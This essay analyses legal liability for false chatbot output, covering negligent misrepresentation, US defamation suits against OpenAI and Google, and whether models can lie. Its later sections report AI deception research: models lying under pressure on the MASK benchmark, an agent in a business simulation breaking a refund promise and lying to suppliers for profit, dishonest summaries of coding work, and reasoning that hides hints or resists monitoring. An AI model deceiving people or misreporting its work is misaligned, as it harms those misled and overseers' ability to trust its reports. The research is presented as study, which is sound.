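A person who relied on a false statement may be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation even if nobody was dishonest. For decades English judges took *Derry v Peek* to rule out most such claims for purely financial losses outside a contract. The House of Lords changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was about to book space for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay if Easipower did not. The agency had its own bank ask Easipower's bank whether the company was financially sound. Easipower's bank gave a favourable answer, Easipower collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

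The judges held that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care even without a contract. This requires a special relationship, in which the speaker takes on responsibility for the answer and knows, or ought to know, that the other side will rely on it, and the reliance must be reasonable. The agency still lost because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

American courts impose similar limits, and both would have been obstacles for Nay's customers. The appeals court found that the auditors owed them no common-law duty, because the auditors had not specifically foreseen that this limited group might suffer from a careless audit. The customers also admitted they had never relied on the auditors' reports.

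A patient who asks a hospital-comparison website's chatbot about the surgeon is in a better position. The website's operator offers the chatbot to help patients choose a surgeon, and can easily foresee that she will cancel the operation and pay more elsewhere. Wong argues in *Chatbots duty of care* that English law probably imposes a duty on a company that markets a chatbot as an intelligent assistant, although the only decision directly on this question seems to be the Canadian one against Air Canada. The Taskforce would look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. A person who passes on an answer labelled as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

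The surgeon herself can't normally use this kind of claim, because she did not rely on the sentence.

Chatbot companies will compare their warnings that answers may be wrong to the bank's disclaimer. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable disclaimer, as the House of Lords did in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), which concerned a careless survey of a modest house. But a warning can still make it unreasonable to rely on an answer, and so can a chatbot's reputation. A company whose chatbot is notorious for inventing facts might therefore escape liability for an error that would make a more trusted competitor liable.

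## Defamation suits over chatbot output

The surgeon's best remaining claim is defamation. In the United States, the fault she must prove depends on whether she is a public figure. The Supreme Court set the main rules between 1964 and 1974, in cases about statements in a newspaper, a televised speech and a magazine. Plaintiffs filed at least six American defamation suits over AI output in the two years to November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Judges have begun to apply the old rules to these suits.

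### The rules on fault

In 1960, a group of civil-rights supporters bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times about the treatment of black students in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement got some details wrong, saying, for example, that the authorities had arrested Martin Luther King seven times rather than four. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures.

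The newspaper's own files contained reports that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. The Court said this did not prove that the newspaper knew about the errors, because the guilty state of mind must belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. An AI developer can make the same argument about its training data. Even if the data includes the surgeon's entry in the medical register, it doesn't follow that anyone at the company knows she kept her licence.

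In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a political candidate in Louisiana had read out on television a union member's false accusation against a deputy sheriff without checking it. The Court held that failing to check is not by itself reckless, even if a prudent person would have checked. The speaker must actually have had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. But a speaker can't avoid liability just by testifying that he believed it. A jury may infer that he had doubts if he made the story up, based it entirely on an anonymous phone call, had obvious reasons to distrust his source, or repeated something wildly improbable.

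Private plaintiffs have less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist". The Court held that states may let private plaintiffs win without proving actual malice, but may not impose liability without any fault. Most states chose negligence as the standard. The Court also held that private plaintiffs who do not prove actual malice can recover compensation only for actual injury, and cannot recover punitive damages. Later decisions confined this limit to speech on matters of public concern. The Court also recognised an intermediate group, people who are public figures only in connection with a controversy they have joined. A surgeon who campaigns on television against a new operation might be a public figure in that debate but a private person otherwise.

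### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought the suit, alleging harassment over its political beliefs. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that Riehl, who already had a copy of the complaint, pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. ChatGPT responded that it had no internet access and could not read the document, but after Riehl tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway. This summary described the suit as accusing the group's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement, and identified that person as Mark Walters.

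Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host. The real lawsuit was not about embezzlement, and Riehl, a member of the group's board, found within an hour and a half that the summary was false. Walters sued OpenAI.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Cason gave three reasons, which *AI One Year On* (Tedone, 2026) describes as independent of each other.

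First, Cason held that the summary did not defame Walters. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and had just read that ChatGPT could not open the document. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that its knowledge ended at a date before the lawsuit. Cason also applied a subjective test, under which the summary was not defamatory because Riehl had not believed it.

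The second reason was lack of fault. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI did less. Cason wrote that he offered no evidence on either point (order quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no expert to contradict this. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes invent facts. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error no matter how hard it had worked to prevent them.

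Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. By Walters's own account, 1.2 million people hear each 15-minute segment of his programme. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, and he failed because he had not even shown negligence.

Finally, Walters had no damages to recover, since he admitted in his deposition that the summary had not harmed him. The law sometimes presumes harm when a statement accuses somebody of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires for such damages.

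The ruling binds no other court, and the facts strongly favored OpenAI. The only known reader had the real document and didn't believe the false summary, and Walters, the plaintiff, conceded that he had lost nothing. Goldman, a law professor who thinks Walters should never have sued, says the decision therefore offers only limited guidance.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's suit is at a much earlier stage. It lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these statements, at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, and he had abused an ex-wife, taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says all of this is invented, including the ex-wife and the sources the tools cited. Google doesn't contend that any of it is true.

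Starbuck says he had warned Google several times. In December 2023, he posted on X that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged Google's chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day. After he posted again in February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department, the second two days before the earliest statement on his list.

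The complaint also relies on two claims that Google's AI allegedly generated about itself. One was that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 unique users. The other was that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias designed to damage the reputation of individuals" with whom Google's executives disagree politically.

Google asked the court to dismiss the complaint. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate, and said he had not named "a single person who was actually misled". Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused the request on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). In that court, a complaint survives if the plaintiff could possibly win on the facts alleged. Federal courts apply a stricter standard, requiring a plausible case. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution,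 2026), a recorded discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls Delaware's rules unusually permissive.

Adams let Starbuck rely on the AI's statements about itself. Google pointed out that Starbuck accuses its AI of constantly making false statements about him, yet wants the court to trust its count of users. Adams answered that to reject the count she would have to infer that all of the AI's output was false, and at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. The AI might keep track of its users and have counted correctly. It might also be able to examine its own design and have reported the bias accurately. She called this second theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence.

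Both admissions are poor evidence. A language model has no access to its conversations with other users unless it has been connected to those records, and its internal numbers don't contain a readable account of what its developers intended. The chatbot may have invented the figure of 2,843,917, as it invented the year in its sentence about the surgeon. Google's records are much better evidence of who saw the statements.

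To support his claim that people saw the chatbot's statements, Starbuck also alleged that a woman had asked him whether the assault allegations were true and that a stranger had expressed the belief that he took part in the riot. Adams noted that Delaware law, unlike Cason's subjective test, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

The most important allegation about actual malice concerned the letters to Google's legal department, which the court has not seen. Adams thought it possible that they described the same 22 statements, reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and led to no action. This reading is generous because the letters came before every statement on the list. They could have described the claim about the shooting, dated 17 October, only if the AI had already made it before 12 August. Under *Sullivan*, Starbuck will eventually have to prove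 actual malice in the particular people responsible, and Adams was unwilling to assume that Google's lawyers were not among them.

Google also argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had alleged no harm it recognises. The Nichols decision also established that Tennessee courts do not presume damages. Adams found that Starbuck's alleged distress, including his fear of an attack on his family, was enough under either state's law.

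Adams left the largest questions open. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she took no position on that. She did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers have, because the complaint didn't mention them and she could not tell which users had seen them. She did not have to consider Section 230 either, because Google's arguments concerned only damages, publication and actual malice. Walters's complaint had also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, and he lost only when he had to produce evidence.

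### Keene and Wolf River

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One version cited Wikipedia, which contained no such claim. The series may explain the error, since in it Keene tries to get a confession from a suspected serial killer.

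Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let part of the case proceed. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared with the statements. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, alleging that the overviews again described him as having a life sentence in June 2026 and as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny published its report the next day.

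Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the best evidence of harm. According to PPC Land, the company's managers searched Google in September 2024 and read that it was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. Google's AI cited four sources, including a press release about a real case against other solar companies, but none mentioned Wolf River.

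In March 2025 one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims, and a non-profit organisation ended projects worth about $174,000, citing the supposed lawsuits. The company has documented about $388,000 in terminated contracts and seeks more than $110 million. Google said that it "acted quickly to fix it", but a version of the claim still appeared on 11 November 2025.

Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court, and Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back in January 2026. Federal courts can hear such disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) explains that Google knew early on that the case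 qualified, because Wolf River had already sent it a letter claiming more than $24 million, and that Google had waited too long to move the case.

The reasons Walters lost do not clearly apply to Wolf River. Readers believed the statement, and the company can point to specific contracts it lost. It is also not a public figure, so it has to prove only negligence.

### Failure to act after notice

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) discusses two ways to prove that an AI company was at fault. One is to show that the company kept publishing a statement after someone told it the statement was false. This suits public figures, because a company that has seen convincing proof of an error and lets it continue has at least serious doubts about the statement. Starbuck and Keene both rely on this theory.

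This approach has gaps because the company escapes liability for everything its chatbot says before the first complaint, and the surgeon may never learn what the chatbot tells patients in private chats. She also has to complain about the specific false statement. Keene told Google in 2025 that he was not serving a life sentence, so he has strong evidence in the June 2026 overview that repeated the false claim. But he could hardly have told Google in 2025 that he was not a drug kingpin unless an overview had already called him one. If a chatbot invented a new accusation each week, the company could avoid liability indefinitely because no one would have complained about that accusation yet.

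A court could close part of this gap by asking what a complaint reveals about the cause of the error. If the overviews keep confusing Keene with another man, one complaint should alert Google to the confusion and to every falsehood that follows from it. It would be harder to argue that Starbuck's complaint about an invented link to a white supremacist warned Google about an invented shooting. But a long run of fabrications about one person might warn Google that the next accusation will be false too.

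If a developer can't remove a false claim from a model, it can have a separate program check the output before users see it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name stops the false claim, but it also blocks true answers about everyone with that name. A better filter would block only the false claim, though it would have to recognise every paraphrase.

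### Negligent design

The other theory is that the company built or released its system carelessly. The surgeon could sue on this theory over the first false answer, without first complaining to anyone. It mainly helps private plaintiffs, because under *St. Amant* carelessness does not prove actual malice.

Walters made a crude version of this argument when he said that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT. Cason's answer to that broad claim was sound, since no developer can eliminate every error. A more careful plaintiff would identify a specific precaution that the company failed to take. Volokh's article suggests, for example, that software could check whether a quotation exists before the model attributes it to someone. Google's overview about Wolf River would have failed an even simpler check of whether the cited sources mentioned Wolf River, because none of the four did.

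American courts sometimes weigh precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about surgeons' licences and makes ten false accusations, each doing $1,000 of damage on average. The probability of a false accusation is 1 percent per question, so the expected harm is $10 per question. If checking the register costs one cent per question and would catch these errors, skipping the check is plainly careless.

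The surgeon would still need to show what reasonable companies do. Goldman points out that OpenAI more or less sets its industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. Hand, however, did not treat an industry's usual practice as a complete defense. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried such radios then, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A Georgia court might not follow him in a defamation case, since the test Cason used refers to the skill that members of the profession normally exercise.

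### Error rates and knowledge

AI companies reply that knowing an error rate is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. AEI, an American think tank, quotes OpenAI's argument in the Walters case that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI was even aware of the output" before Riehl read it. As under the English fraud offence, this reply is strong if the company knows only a low overall error rate, but weaker if it knows the error rate for a narrow category of statements.

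An editor who arranges to print every tip from an informant he knows is wrong half the time has obvious reasons to distrust the source, and it would be odd to excuse the false tips because nobody read them before they went to press. A company that knows half of its chatbot's accusations against surgeons are false is in much the same position. The company could still answer that *Sullivan* requires doubts about the statement itself, and that its engineers never thought about the particular surgeon who is suing. To argue that the company knew of the errors, a plaintiff would need its internal test results, which is one reason discovery matters so much to Starbuck.

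### Does a disclaimer work?

A disclaimer may persuade a court that no reasonable reader would take an AI company's output as fact, so that the output is not defamatory. It may also be evidence that the company was careful, or at least not reckless. OpenAI's terms of service, which AEI quotes, state that output "may not always be accurate" and that users must evaluate it. Cason accepted both arguments. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google made the first argument in Keene's case in January 2026, claiming that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts.

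According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI has also suggested that its output can never really be a statement of fact because it is "probabilistic". This confuses how a machine produces a sentence with what a reader learns from it. Under *Milkovich*, the test is what a reasonable reader would take from the words, and a patient who reads that a named surgeon lost her licence in 2019 sees a name, an event and a date.

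Riehl's experience is weak evidence that disclaimers work. He had the real complaint and belonged to the group that had filed it, so he would probably have caught the error without any warning. Wolf River's customers had no such advantage. PPC Land reports that Google's disclaimer appeared only after a click on "Show more" and said that generative AI is experimental and that people who want legal advice should consult a professional. It did not warn that the lawsuit might not exist. Some customers cancelled even after Wolf River's lawyer told them the claims were false, so a more prominent warning might not have saved those contracts.

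A false statement by a chatbot can harm the person it describes even if the reader takes the disclaimer seriously. A patient who knows that a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time can reasonably believe most of what it tells her. Suppose it tells her that her surgeon has no licence. Even if she knew that half of its accusations against surgeons were false, a 50 percent chance that this one was true would be a good reason to choose another surgeon. Under Cason's subjective test, which asks whether the reader believed the statement, the surgeon would then have no claim against the company despite losing the patient.

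Courts could measure the effect of a disclaimer with the kind of survey they use in advertising cases. An expert might show the answer about the surgeon to 300 people with the disclaimer and to another 300 without it. If 66 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second say they would avoid her, the disclaimer has done little to protect her reputation.

There are still reasons to give disclaimers some legal weight. They encourage companies to be open about their products' faults, as AEI argues, and a warned user can check an answer before acting on it. But a newspaper could not escape libel law by printing on every front page that some of its stories may be wrong. The surgeon never agreed to the chatbot's terms of service, and a screenshot of the answer can circulate without them. Wolf River's chief executive said that competitors repeated the false claim to potential customers,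 who may never have seen Google's page. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, they will end suits of this kind. AI developers would then have something close to immunity. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a New York University law clinic, supporting neither side, warned the Georgia court against such immunity.

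A disclaimer should count for even less once a company knows that a particular statement is false, because a warning that answers may contain mistakes does not remove that knowledge. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

Courts could reasonably distinguish general warnings from specific ones. A notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside every answer, true or false, so it gives a patient no reason to doubt a particular accusation against a doctor. If the chatbot says it could not open the medical register and is guessing, the patient learns that the accusation has no basis. In Walters v. OpenAI, the journalist Frederick Riehl received a specific warning when ChatGPT told him it could not read the document he wanted summarised. OpenAI could therefore have won on those facts even if the court had ignored its terms of service.

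## Whether an AI model can know that it speaks falsely

The laws that require knowledge or intent look for it in people and companies. When a chatbot invents a sentence about a surgeon, they may not find it, because nobody at the company knew that the sentence existed. This suggests a general argument for putting AI output beyond the reach of these laws:

1. Perjury, fraud and defamation of a public figure require a speaker who knows that a statement is false, or at least doubts it.
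2. A language model knows nothing and intends nothing.
3. Therefore nothing a model writes can be a lie in law.

The conclusion is too broad even if both premises are true, because the guilty speaker can be a human, such as a clinic owner who instructs a chatbot to lie about rival surgeons. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that criminal law's doctrine of innocent agency treats even an unwitting person as the tool of whoever used them to commit a crime. The argument applies only to what Ashton, following the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, calls a "hard AI crime", where the system learned the harmful conduct without anybody asking for it.

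In those cases the model can't be guilty today, whatever goes on inside it, because the law does not treat it as a person. Its owner can't be guilty as an accomplice either, because an accomplice must assist someone else's crime. It still matters whether a model can know anything, because a company that lets its model deceive people looks much worse than one whose model makes mistakes, and a legislature might want to treat the two differently.

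### The case that models cannot lie

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con", because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. In Rehak's account, a language model only recombines its training text, without using the meaning of the words. Its makers set its goals, and any unpredictability comes from random numbers they chose to build in. Rehak concludes that people should bring their claims against the companies, which have interests of their own and may well know the truth.

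Some of these reasons would also imply that humans cannot lie. An employee also gets her goals from somebody else, but she can still lie to a customer for her employer. And a jury in a fraud trial does not have to decide whether the defendant's brain could have done otherwise.

The point about predicting words is more serious, but it describes how the model outputs text and doesn't settle what happens inside the model to produce it. The model might contain something that tracks whether a statement is true, and its output might depart from that for a purpose. Experiments can test this once someone has defined the terms. Rehak's advice about whom to sue is sound whatever those experiments show.

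### Intent without a mind

Ashton wanted a definition of intent that courts could apply to any algorithm, and built it from English and American criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

- **Free agency.** It could have acted differently.
- **Knowledge.** It can observe or infer the result.
- **Foreseeable causality.** By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
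- **Aim.** It aims at the result, or it had alternatives that, by its own estimate, were less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. Intent depends on what the agent believes about the world when it acts, even if those beliefs are wrong.

Suppose the rival clinic's chatbot tells a patient that the surgeon has lost her licence, and the patient cancels the operation. The chatbot could have given another answer. If it has access to the clinic's bookings and can predict how patients respond, it also meets the knowledge and causality conditions. It then meets the last condition as well, because answering "she is licensed" would have made a cancellation less likely.

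This last step infers intent too easily. By the same logic, a chatbot that truthfully reports a revoked licence intends to cause alarm, because it had a less alarming answer available, and a weather service that forecasts rain intends people to carry umbrellas. Ashton replies that courts already reason this way. For example, a jury infers that someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at a person's head meant harm. But jurors know a lot about why people fire guns, and they have no comparable experience of chatbots.

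The law also treats some side effects as intended. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money doesn't need the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton cites the view that it is enough for the tort of deceit, so a speaker who knows a statement is false need only know that the listener will almost certainly act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a later, formal definition of intent that meets several of Ashton's criteria but counts only the results that the agent wants. A chatbot trained purely to please patients might therefore not intend to cause a cancellation under that definition, but still have enough intent for deceit.

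### A formal definition of deception

Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. Write φ for a proposition, such as "the surgeon lost her licence". A speaker S deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
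2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring one policy to another. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

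In the earlier example of the rival clinic's chatbot, the developer trains the chatbot by giving it two points whenever a patient moves to the clinic and one point for an accurate answer. The chatbot can read the medical register, which shows that the surgeon is licensed. The patient trusts what the chatbot tells her.

| Answer | Points if the patient acts on the answer | Points if she will move anyway |
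|---|---|---|
| "She has her licence" | 1 | 3 |
| "She lost her licence" | 2 | 2 |

The chatbot earns more points for the false answer only if it changes the patient's decision. If she were going to move anyway, the truth would earn more, and a chatbot that maximises points would tell it. It therefore gives the false answer to make her move, which satisfies the first condition. She cancels as she would if she had seen a revoked licence, and she would have kept her appointment if she had seen the valid one, so she has a false belief. The chatbot would answer "lost" whatever the register showed, so by this definition it does not believe that the surgeon lost the licence, and it has therefore deceived the patient.

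If a chatbot is rewarded only for accuracy, has no access to the register and guesses wrong, it has made a mistake. It gains nothing from the patient's decision, so its answer would be the same even if that decision were already certain.

The third condition covers both a speaker who believes the opposite of what it says and one who would say the same thing whether or not it was true. The second case is close to recklessness as Lord Herschell described it in *Derry v Peek*.

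This definition of belief separates lies from mistakes, though philosophers may object that it is too broad, since by the same definition a thermostat believes that the room is cold. Researchers can test the definition by changing the register entry and running the same model again, which nobody can do with a human witness.

This approach is harder to apply to commercial chatbots, because their developers don't publish a table of rewards and training can leave habits that no longer match the rewards. Sahbane and colleagues used two games small enough for a program to check every possible situation. During training, they used this check to reject any policy that deceived the other player, and the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. A cruder method, which stopped the agent from influencing the other player at all, failed in the game where the agent could score only by giving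 useful information.

### Asking with and without pressure

Experiments on real language models usually compare what a model writes when it has a reason to state a falsehood with what it writes when it has none. The best-known test of this kind is MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote more than 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact that is easy to check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. (It was 11.4 percent.)

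The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. In one, the model privately receives the true facts, along with instructions that encourage it to tell the user a different story. In another, the researchers check whether the model repeats a falsehood it has already told.

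In most cases, the researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the replies conflict, they treat the model as having no belief about the fact, so its statement can't count as a lie. Otherwise, a second model identifies what each answer asserts, and a program compares the assertions. The model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. Vague answers such as "some people say" do not count as lies.

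Among the models for which Ren and colleagues report full results, none was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but scored lower on honesty (rank correlations with computing power of 0.87 and −0.60), so these falsehoods did not come from ignorance.

Developers have since adopted the test, sometimes with changes:

| Model | Dishonest answers | Version of the test |
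|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | Original, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | Original, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | Original, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 43% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified by xAI, April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | Obvious role-play excluded, August 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | Obvious role-play excluded, August 2026 |

The Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and the last two from xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6. Both the model and the scoring changed between April and August, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement is real. The new scoring is defensible, since an actor playing a liar is not lying. But it depends on whether the model is obviously playing a part, and a patient talking to the chatbot that poses as Anna the nurse may not know it is playing one.

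Results for other models vary just as widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45 percent for Meta's Code World Model and 88.3 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored worse on MASK than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to follow instructions to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning before answering, the model recognised that the claim was false but asserted it anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

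MASK has three limits that matter to lawyers. It does not measure intent, because its designers built the intention to mislead into the scenarios. It does not count omissions as lies, so Samuel Bronston's reply about his company's account in Zurich would count as evasion. A score also does not predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the secret impostor in a game of deception, and found no statistically significant relationship. Courts are generally wary of inferring from a person's character that they lied on a particular occasion, and they should be equally wary of inferring it from a model's MASK score.

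### Signals inside the model

A probe is a small statistical program that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes text. Researchers train it on examples, such as true and false sentences, and test whether it can classify new ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that their probes distinguished true sentences from false ones with 71 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) then found that such probes could fail on sentences containing the word "not", which suggests that the probes had learned to detect something other than truth.

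Researchers later built probes to detect deception instead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered them too weak to rely on as a defence.

Deception also takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular types. It describes Liar's Bench, a collection of test cases that includes strategic omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths. A detector trained on plain lies may miss these forms, which a rule requiring only literal truth would encourage.

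A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use, so changing the signal and watching the output gives better evidence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted Llama-3.3-70B's internal numbers in a direction associated with honesty, which raised its MASK score from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent, depending on the method. This strongly suggests that something inside the model relates to whether it reports what it knows. It doesn't show that the model has a conscious intention, though no fraud statute mentions consciousness.

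### Deception that nobody requested

In many MASK cases a human supplies the bad intent by asking for the falsehood, and the law can already deal with that person. Business simulations are closer to a hard AI crime because the human sets only a goal.

In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a vending-machine business for a simulated year and told it to make as much money as it could. When a customer complained about an expired item, the model promised a refund and then decided not to pay it, reasoning that every dollar counted. It also told suppliers that it bought only from them while it was ordering from others.

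The supplier emails fit Ward's definition well. The model's own orders contradicted the claim, and the claim's obvious use was to get a lower price. Researchers could confirm this by fixing the price in advance and checking whether the model stopped making the claim. The refund is more ambiguous. If the model promised to pay and only later decided not to, it broke a promise it may have meant at the time. Under American law, a promise is fraudulent only if the speaker never intended to keep it.

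Nobody lost money, since the customers and suppliers were simulated. If a real company's agent did the same, its supplier probably could not prove that any employee knew the claim was false. But the company begins to look reckless if it knows that the agent will deceive people to make money and still tells it to make as much as possible.

### Is a model's confession evidence?

One approach is to ask the model itself, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o. After it had answered under pressure, they released it from its role and asked whether its answer had been truthful. With evasive answers excluded, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of cases.

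This impressive result may not show what GPT-4o knew when it answered. When it confessed, the model could see the whole conversation and might have worked out from the text that its answer was false, as any well-informed reader could. One of Ashton's requirements is that a court judge intent as it was at the moment of the act. A simple control would be to show the same conversations to a different model. If that model identified the lies equally well, the confession would add no evidence of what GPT-4o knew when it answered.

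A model's confession is even weaker evidence when it concerns matters outside the conversation, like the alleged admissions about users and bias in Starbuck's suit against Google. Models' descriptions of their own work are also unreliable. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which were 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 percent for the newer Fable 5. Training can change self-reports too. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its welfare, the model's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

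American evidence law generally lets one side use the other side's own statements against it, including statements by its employees about their work. It is unclear whether a court would extend this to a chatbot's confession. If it did, the jury would still need to hear how easily a leading question can produce such a confession.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because it resembles a memo from the time of the events. A line noting that the register shows a valid licence, followed by an answer that the surgeon lost it, would be very damaging, though the absence of such a line proves little. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models it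 tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which may make it harder to monitor.

### Could a probe meet a standard of proof?

Suppose the surgeon's expert uses a probe that flags 95 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones, and it flags the sentence about her licence. The strength of this evidence depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of a million answers the probe flags 950 deceptive ones and 9,990 honest ones. Only about 9 percent of the flagged answers are deceptive, far short of even the civil standard.

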